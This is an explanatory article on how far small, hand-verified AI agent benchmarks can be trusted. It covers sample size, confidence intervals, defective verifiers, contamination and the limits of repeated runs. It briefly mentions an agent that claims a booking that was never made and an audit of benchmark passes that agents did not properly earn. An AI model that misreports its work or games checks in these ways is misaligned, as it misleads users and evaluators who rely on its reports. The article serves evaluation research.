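# How far small, hand-verified benchmarks of AI agents can be trusted: sample size, task errors, model-written content and contamination

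## What a small hand-verified benchmark measures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success on each one, and usually report the result as a single percentage. Older benchmarks compared a model's answers with a list of correct ones, but an agent's work ends in something harder to grade, such as edited files or a changed database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of grading agents to the need to build both an environment for the agent to act in and a fair test of the result. Each task therefore takes considerable effort, and many agent benchmarks consist of a few dozen to a few hundred tasks that people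 have checked by hand.

### One task, from request to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an invented online shop and an invented airline. In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. A second language model plays Davis, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has the shop's policy document and 15 tools, which are small programs that look up or change records in a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

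When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the end state that the builders consider correct. Here, the only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts Davis asked about. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It can word its replies as it likes and look up any information, but it fails if it promises a refund and the database shows no return. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a seat when no reservation exists.

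A *task* is one benchmark item. It consists of an instruction, an environment (in this example, the database, tools, policy and simulated customer) and a verifier. The *verifier* determines whether the task was passed, and can be a set of tests, a comparison of end states, or a judge. The *reference solution* is the answer, patch or end state that the benchmark's builders consider correct. Anthropic recommends that task writers also use it to check the task, because a known solution that passes the verifier proves that the task is solvable and that the verifier works. A *run*, also called a trial or rollout, is one attempt by an agent at one task. Runs of the same task can end differently because both the agent and the simulated customer generate new text each time.

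Coding tasks have the same parts. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how its verifier works. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, and has to edit the code. The verifier then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and that should pass after the agent's edits. It also runs tests that passed both before and after that fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken something else. The developers' fix is the reference solution, and the agent sees neither the fix nor the tests.

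An agent is a model combined with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. A model cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so a benchmark score applies to the model and scaffold together. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested the model GPT-4o on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and counted how often its entries would have earned a medal. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% of attempts in three different scaffolds. The two weaker scaffolds tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while the strongest kept prompting the model to improve its entry for up to 24 hours. More recently, *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) found a smaller effect on 100 everyday computer tasks, where the averages for five current scaffolds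 lay between 42.9% and 45.2%. Scaffolds may have matured, or everyday tasks may demand less of them than a day-long competition does.

### The quantity behind the score

Take an invented agent that attempts 50 customer-service tasks once each and passes 35. Its *pass rate*, the share of tasks passed, is 70%. (With several runs per task, the pass rate is the average over runs, which many papers write as pass@1.)

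Read literally, the 70% describes those 50 tasks and no others. Hardly anyone cares about them for their own sake. A company thinking of deploying the agent wants to know how it would handle the requests that customers are going to bring, and the 50 tasks are of interest as examples of such requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this idea precise by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. On each task $t$ in that population the agent has some chance of success $p(t)$, and the quantity of interest is the average

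$$\mu = \sum_t w(t)\,p(t),$$

where the weight $w(t)$ is the probability of drawing task $t$. The observed pass rate, $\hat p = 35/50 = 0.70$, is an estimate of $\mu$.

The value of $\mu$ depends on the task weights as well as the agent's chance of success on each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with two tasks, on which an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 and 0.8. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the population, then $\mu = 0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. With the weights swapped, $\mu$ is 0.65 for the same agent.

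*New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A team that reruns the same 50 tasks after every software update to check whether something broke needs only benchmark accuracy. Any claim about what an agent can do in general concerns generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate because the builders could have written 50 different tasks.

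Benchmark builders seldom draw tasks at random from a defined population, so it is often unclear what wider population the tasks represent. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI included as many as it could of the usable tasks that reviewers thought would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. Chan and colleagues chose competitions with clean data and clear goals, and acknowledge that real AI research often has neither. The reviewers of Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 benchmark of scientific workflows led by researchers at Stanford University, reject tasks that leading agents already solve easily. The best agent passes 30% of the remaining tasks. Because these tasks were selected for being hard, that pass rate does not measure the share of a scientist's work that the agent can do.

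The problem extends beyond single benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared the content of agent benchmarks with the human labour market and found the benchmarks concentrated in mathematical and engineering work. Even two benchmarks that appear to test the same skill can represent different populations of tasks. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *TerminalWorld* from recordings of people working in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and reviewed 200 of the tasks by hand. Scores on these tasks had a correlation of only 0.20 with scores on Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of terminal tasks that experts wrote for the purpose. That figure is rough because the comparison covered only eight models, but it gives little reason to treat either score as a measure of terminal skill in general.

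### Why the sets are small

*Hand-verified* means that people have checked that each task has clear instructions, a possible solution and a fair verifier. Anthropic sets a demanding standard: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Few candidate tasks pass this kind of scrutiny. Terminal-Bench-Science received 920 proposals and approved 464. Contributors turned 386 of these into working submissions, and 70 were included in the first release. Its builders attribute the losses to the difficulty of writing tasks that are scientifically interesting, hard for current agents and specified well enough to grade. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded the less carefully vetted ones, and chose 75 of the remaining 586 by hand.

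Expert time is expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal contracts annotated by law students and experienced attorneys at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. That set does not test agents, but an agent task needs comparable expertise as well as a working environment. Each added task also has to be maintained, because its environment can change. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes an early task in which the agent had to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

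Running an agent can be expensive, which also helps keep benchmarks small. MLE-bench allows 24 hours with a graphics processor for each competition, so a single pass through the set takes up to 1,800 processor hours. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours a task, and one model, Sonnet 5, used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on its leaderboard run. But expense cannot be the whole explanation, because τ-bench has only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, even though a shop conversation cost about $0.61 in 2024, counting both the agent and the simulated customer. The work of writing and checking tasks presumably limited its size.

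The table gives the sizes of four well-known benchmarks. The count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes from *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | What the verifier checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | Books, changes and cancels flights for simulated customers | Final database and required facts in the replies | Yao and colleagues |
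| MLE-bench | 75 | Builds predictive models for past Kaggle competitions | Whether the entry would have won a medal | Chan and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Compiles, configures, debugs and analyses in a terminal | Tests written for each task | *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Repairs reported problems in Python projects | The project's own tests | OpenAI |

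Newer sets are no larger. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, and version 4.0 dropped eight of them.

Builders defend the small size of these benchmarks as a choice as well as a necessity. Yao and colleagues write that "we trade off quantity for quality", and argue that repeated runs on a small set of good tasks reveal more about an agent than the size of the set would suggest. Anthropic advises teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures make a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets, since the effects worth detecting get smaller. This now applies to the leading models. In Ewington-Pitsos's results, the top three lie within 1.1 percentage points of one another. In a single pass over 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, so the set cannot register a difference that small.

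### Random error and bias

The case for a few good tasks over many poor ones rests on a distinction between two ways for a score to be wrong. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times: the builders write a new set of tasks by the same method, and the agent attempts them afresh. Write $E[\hat p]$ for the average score over all these repetitions. The error in any one score then splits into two parts:

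$$\hat p - \mu = \underbrace{(\hat p - E[\hat p])}_{\text{random error}} + \underbrace{(E[\hat p] - \mu)}_{\text{bias}}$$

Random error is the effect of chance on the result of a particular test. The invented agent passed 35 tasks, but it might have passed 32 or 37 of another 50 tasks of the same kind. This error in the pass rate shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Bias comes from the method, so it would remain however many times the test was repeated.

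Suppose one verifier in ten is broken and rejects everything, and the agent's real success rate is 78%. Its expected score is $0.9 \times 0.78$, or about 70%. Increasing the benchmark from 50 tasks to 5,000 built the same way would not change the expected score. It would only make people more confident in the wrong number. More runs would not help either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that no number of attempts can correct a badly chosen mix of tasks.

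Bias can push a score in either direction. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do the work and still fail. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that τ-bench's verifier would pass an agent that returned an item without first asking the customer to confirm, even though the shop's policy requires it. Zhu and colleagues set out two general requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A task is *defective* when its verifier can reject correct work or accept wrong work, or when nobody could solve it as stated.

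The invented agent's 70% contains random error because the benchmark has only 50 tasks, and chance decides how many of them suit the agent. An agent can also fail a task today that it passed yesterday, which adds more random error. Defective tasks that the reviewers missed bias the score. The emails, records and draft tasks that language models write for benchmark builders can also bias it, if a model does better on material it wrote. Another source of bias is *contamination*, which occurs when tasks or answers reach the agent in its training data or during the test.

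## The margin of error on one agent's score

Chance alone could have moved the invented agent's 70% score several points up or down. To calculate how far, we assume for now that the 50 tasks were drawn independently and at random from the population of interest, that the agent attempts each task once, and that every attempt is graded correctly.

### The standard error and the normal interval

Write $Y_i = 1$ if the agent passes task $i$ and $Y_i = 0$ if it fails. Some tasks are easier than others, but before anyone draws the task, the chance of a pass is simply the average $\mu$. Because $Y_i$ is always 0 or 1, $Y_i^2 = Y_i$, so the variance of a single result (its mean squared distance from $\mu$) is

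$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_i) = E[Y_i^2] - \mu^2 = \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

The pass rate $\hat p$ is the sum of $n$ such results divided by $n$. Variances of independent results add up, and dividing a sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{n\,\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}.$$

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed pass rate and the true one. Since nobody knows $\mu$, analysts put $\hat p$ in its place:

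$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} = 0.065.$$

The invented agent's standard error is therefore 6.5 percentage points. (If a verifier gives partial credit, Miller replaces $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ with the variance of the observed scores.)

According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Miller therefore recommends $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$ as a 95% *confidence interval*. For 35 passes out of 50, this interval runs from 57.3% to 82.7%, a margin of error of almost 13 points either way. The 95% means that if builders kept writing new sets of 50 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain $\mu$.

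The margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it requires four times as many tasks. Anglin (2026) calculated the sample sizes needed for programs that sort texts into categories in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass-or-fail measure. At a true rate of 70%, a margin of 10 points requires 78 cases, 5 points requires 320, and 2.5 points requires 1,288.

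Published error bars follow different conventions. Charts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, show one standard error on each side of the score. For the invented agent, that would be 63.5% to 76.5%, a range that contains the true rate only about two times in three. A reader who took it for a 95% interval would think the score about twice as precise as it is.

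### Where the normal interval breaks down

Putting $\hat p$ in place of $\mu$ gives poor intervals when the score is near 0% or 100%. If the agent passes all 50 tasks, $1-\hat p$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The same problem occurs at 0%. If the agent passes 49, the interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the interval extends below 0% or above 100% when the share of passes or of failures is below $1/(1+n/1.96^2)$. On 50 tasks, this happens with one, two or three passes or failures.

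They found both faults in real results. In a test from the software company LangChain, models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, each of which typed one letter. The test had only 20 questions, and some models' intervals had zero width while others extended past the end of the scale.

Readers can see that an impossible interval is wrong, but a zero-width interval at 100% looks like certainty. This often happens when a good agent is tested on a small set. An agent with a true rate of 95% passes all of 20 tasks with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Whenever it does, the interval shrinks to the single value 100% and excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains this agent's true rate at most 64% of the time.

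### Three intervals that work on small sets

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It tries out every possible value of $\mu$ and computes the standard error from that value instead of from $\hat p$. A value stays in the interval if the observed pass rate lies within $z = 1.96$ of those standard errors:

$$|\hat p - \mu| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $\mu$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

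$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

For 35 of 50 this gives 56.2% to 80.9%. The observed 70% is 1.96 standard errors from each end, but the standard error is 7.0 points if the true rate is 56.2% and 5.6 points if it is 80.9%. The interval therefore extends further below 70% than above it, and its centre is 68.6%. Anglin explains this shift as the effect of adding about four imaginary tasks, half passed and half failed. The Agresti-Coull interval uses almost exactly this method, adding two passes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. Here it gives 56.1% to 80.9%.

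The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, does without the normal distribution altogether and uses exact probabilities for the number of passes, $k$. Its lower end $\mu_L$ is the true rate at which $k$ or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%. At its upper end $\mu_U$, the same holds for $k$ or fewer:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\mu_L^{\,j}(1-\mu_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\mu_U^{\,j}(1-\mu_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

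If an agent solves 35 of 50 tasks, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its true success rate runs from 55.4% to 82.1%. The method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is, but the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

A *Bayesian* analysis starts from a probability distribution over the possible values of $\mu$, called the prior, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

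$$\mu \mid k \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k),$$

whose density is proportional to $\mu^k(1-\mu)^{n-k}$. For the invented agent this is Beta(36, 16), and its middle 95% runs from 56.2% to 80.9%. To a tenth of a point, that matches Wilson's interval, but it has a different meaning. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that this particular range contains $\mu$. Many people read ordinary confidence intervals that way too, which Bowyer and colleagues point out is a mistake.

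| Method | 35 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.3% to 82.7% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 56.2% to 80.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55.4% to 82.1% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 56.2% to 80.9% | 89.6% to 99.5% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

For the invented agent the choice of formula moves each end by less than two points. The number of tasks has a far larger effect, as Wilson intervals for a pass rate of about 70% show at four sizes:

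| Tasks | Passed | Wilson 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48.1% to 85.5% | 37.3 |
| 50 (as in τ-bench's airline set) | 35 | 56.2% to 80.9% | 24.6 |
| 89 (as in Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62 | 59.5% to 78.2% | 18.8 |
| 500 (as in SWE-bench Verified) | 350 | 65.8% to 73.9% | 8.0 |

With 20 tasks, an agent that passes 14 might really succeed less than half the time.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

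The true success rate on a real benchmark is unknown, so nobody can check whether an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues therefore used simulated results. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of passes and failures at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed intervals for every set by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals for each method and level contained the true rate. Repeating the simulation with five different random seeds barely changed the results.

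At every sample size, the normal intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated levels. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated levels on both small and large sets.

The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, also did poorly. It draws 50 results at random from the 50 observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes the pass rate. It repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in these simulations) and takes the middle 95% of the pass rates as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages, since the normal formula gives nearly the same answer with less computing. The bootstrap also shares the normal formula's weakness on small sets. If the agent passed every task, every redrawn set contains only passes,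 and the interval has no width. Anglin fixed this by adding one invented pass and one invented failure before redrawing, which brought the share of intervals containing the true pass rate back to about 95%.

In Anglin's own simulations of sets of 10 to 250 cases, normal intervals were least reliable with fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate. They often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% or less. With true rates between 50% and 70%, they contained it around 92.5% of the time. The invented agent falls in this more reliable range. If its true rate is 70%, an exact calculation for 50 tasks shows that the normal interval would contain that rate 93.5% of the time and Wilson's interval 95.7%.

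Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single score, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. Anglin finds all the methods acceptable except the normal interval and the plain bootstrap, and slightly prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple. A Clopper-Pearson interval still makes sense when missing the true rate would have serious consequences and guaranteed coverage justifies a few extra points of width.

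Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works well enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many tasks that takes, and they deliberately name no cut-off. They add that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large sets. They also tested how a mismatched prior affects the Bayesian method, by generating results from true rates clustered near the middle, top or bottom of the scale while the analysis still treated all rates as equally likely. The resulting intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, which is safer than too narrow, and the effect faded quickly as the number of questions grew.

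### When the count is zero

Safety tests often end with a count of zero. Suppose a developer gives an agent 20 tasks in which it could do harm, for example by deleting a customer's records, and it never does. If the agent's true rate of harmful acts is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

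For 20 tasks the bound is 13.9%. An agent that does harm in one task out of eight on average would still have a 7% chance of completing all 20 without doing any. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies this calculation to an automatic evaluator that produced no false positives on 20 components. The paper had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, so the evaluator met the standard, but it does not conclude that the evaluator never produces false positives. Setting the tolerance first matters because almost any bound can look acceptable after a clean result.

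The bound is one-sided because only the upper end matters. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, the form that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses. For 20 tasks that is 16.8%, higher than the one-sided bound, so a report should state which kind of limit it gives. Wilson's interval also works for zero counts, with an upper limit of $z^2/(n+z^2)$. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited passes that agents had not properly earned, and it uses Wilson's interval because many of its rates were near zero. If such an audit found nothing wrong in any of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks, the limit would be 4.1%.

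The one-sided bound is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 tasks and 6% for 50. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) computes the exact bounds for larger sets of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If the model gives no harmful answers, the bound is 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

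The same formula shows how large a test must be. If a model does harm once in 100 prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to bring the model's chance of a clean result below 5%. If it does harm once in 1,000, the test needs nearly 3,000. An agent with that lower rate would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, but if that agent handled 10,000 requests a day, it would do harm ten times a day. Hand-verified agent benchmarks are usually even smaller than StrongREJECT, so a clean result on one of them can rule out only frequent harm.

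### Whether the tasks are a sample at all

All the intervals above depend on treating the tasks as a random sample. Miller makes that assumption on purpose, to study the skill behind the score. The opposing view is that the tasks are everything the benchmark measures, so the score is uncertain only because the agent might do better or worse on another attempt. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) takes this position on language models that screen abstracts for reviews of scientific literature. Once a model has classified every abstract for a review, the results cover the complete population, and anyone who reports a confidence interval has to explain what wider population it refers to.

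The two views can give very different margins for the same score. Suppose the invented agent always passes 30 of its 50 tasks, always fails 10, and passes each of the other 10 half the time. Its expected score is 35, or 70%. If it attempted the same 50 tasks again, it would pass between 32 and 38 of them (64% to 76%) about 98% of the time. For new tasks from the same population, the margin is still Wilson's 56% to 81%. If the agent behaved identically every time, the first range would shrink to 70% and the second would not change.

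In Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the formulas show where the difference comes from. With one run per task, and with $p_i$ for the agent's chance of success on task $i$, the variance of the score is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}}_{\text{tasks as a sample}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}}_{\text{tasks as a fixed set}}.$$

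The extra term, $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. In the example it is 0.16 and the run-to-run term is 0.05. They add up to 0.21, which is the $0.7 \times 0.3$ in the standard error. One run per task is enough to estimate only the total, so estimating the fixed-set margin requires several runs of each task.

In practice too, differences between tasks can account for most of the variation in results. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Treating all the runs as independent produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide for the same 99.

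The fixed-set margin, which covers only the variation between repeated runs, suits a team that reruns the same 50 tasks after each software update. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds two more cases: a driving theory test whose questions are all published, and a list of important open problems that someone wants solved for their own sake. Wang argues that on most other benchmarks, the uncertainty must also include the choice of questions.

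Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the ordinary standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence remains too weak to say which would do better on new questions. Both views are sound for their own question, but it is a mistake to report the narrow fixed-set margin alongside a claim about an agent's general ability.

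The sample view also has a weakness when the tasks were not drawn at random. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a programming website, which they describe as a complete count of one period, not a random draw. They therefore call the population view an idealisation and report both margins. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat tasks as draws from each benchmark's own process of construction and grading. The population is then the tasks that the same builders might have written and kept under the same rules. This reading of the interval is defensible but narrow. Hardy and colleagues warn that good performance on more tasks of that kind does not show that the benchmark represents real-world use. Even this reading assumes that tasks are independent, so if several share a database or a set of documents, the true margin is wider than the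 formulas give.

The way tasks are selected can leave an agent's success rate in use outside the interval. Suppose the 50-task set excludes all the requests that agents already handle easily, which make up half of what customers bring. If the invented agent succeeds on 95% of those and 70% of the rest, its success rate in use is 82.5%, above the top of Wilson's interval. With 500 tasks chosen the same way, the interval would end at 73.9%, even further below the rate in use.

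The remedy is to define the population first and draw from it at random. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* selected tasks for one of its benchmarks by stratified sampling, dividing a list of 731 into groups and drawing from each. A company could take 50 requests at random from last month's records and have people write a verifier for each. The range from 56% to 81% would then describe how the agent would have handled last month's requests, as long as the company did not drop the ones that were hard to verify.

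## Why repeating the runs does not replace more tasks

Writing and checking new tasks is expensive, while rerunning an agent on existing tasks takes only computing time. Suppose the invented agent attempts each of its 50 tasks five times and passes 175 of the 250 runs. Its score is still 70%. The extra runs average out the agent's inconsistency, but they don't provide five times as much evidence, because the score still depends on which 50 tasks the builders happened to write.

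### The two parts of the variance

The variance of a score depends on differences between tasks and on differences between runs of the same task, as the previous section showed. The *between-task variance*, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of $p_i$, the agent's chance of success on task $i$. The *within-task variance*, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks.

If the agent attempts each task $m$ times, its average on task $i$ differs from $p_i$ by a chance error with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$. The task averages therefore have a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$. The score is the mean of $n$ such averages from independent tasks, so

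$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second. Miller derives this split for language-model tests in general, and Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply it to agents. They summarise the two parts in one number, the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

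This is the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. If $\rho = 1$, the agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, and a rerun adds no information. If $\rho = 0$, the agent has the same chance on every task, and a rerun is as good as a new task. For pass-or-fail results the two variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right].$$

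Suppose the invented agent has an intraclass correlation of 0.7. Its total variance of 0.21 splits into 0.147 between tasks and 0.063 within them. With one run per task, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/50}$, or 6.5 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 5.6 points, and no number of runs would reduce it below 5.4. The next table gives the standard error, in points, for a score of 70% on 50 tasks.

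| Intraclass correlation | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Another way to express this is the *effective number of tasks*, which is the number of independent tasks, run once each, that would give the same precision. For $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each, it is $nm/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For the invented agent's 250 runs, it is about 66, and rerunning the same 50 tasks could never raise it above $50/0.7$, or about 71.

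### Error bars that leave out the tasks

The most common mistake is to treat all 250 runs as independent. The formula from the previous section then gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/250}$, or 2.9 points, about half the correct 5.6. The 2.9 figure would be right for 250 different tasks, but Miller warns against pooling repeated runs this way because several answers to one question are not independent.

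Mustahsan and colleagues' own data show how far off the pooled formula can be. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The model scored 22.7%. Pooling all 3,392 runs would give a margin of 1.4 points either way, but the interval they report runs from 14.0% to 31.4%, a margin of nearly 9 points. (Oddly, the paper also prints the pooled formula as a recommended standard error, which its reported intervals rightly ignore.)

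Another mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and compute the margin from the spread of the total scores. All those totals come from the same tasks, so their spread reflects only run-to-run noise. Wang finds this error in the intervals of the Terminal-Bench paper. The data company Snorkel AI lists a leading agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 84.7%, plus or minus 2.1 points, which it labels a 95% confidence interval. With one run per task, a margin that small at that score would require about 1,130 independent tasks. The benchmark has 89, so the interval is far too narrow for any claim about terminal tasks in general.

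### How large the intraclass correlation is

On all 165 GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and GPT-5, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, the correlations for eight model setups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The invented agent's 0.7 is realistic but towards the high end. The lowest value, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where the model scored 6.6%. At 0.30, five runs cut the standard error by about a third, so repetition is much more useful than at 0.7.

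Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One contains word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question and more from one question to the next. Rerunning the logic questions would therefore improve precision more than rerunning the table questions.

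Mustahsan and colleagues also treat the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's reliability, and suggest using it to choose between agents with similar scores. This is risky because the correlation depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. For example, an agent that passes every task nine times out of ten has an intraclass correlation of zero, though few customers would call it unreliable.

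Estimates of the correlation from only a few runs are also too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. This happens because observed task averages differ partly by luck, which adds $\sigma_w^2/m$ to their variance. Subtracting an estimate of that amount before computing the correlation removes most of the error.

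### Run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and tested each combination at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Each of the 12 setups attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

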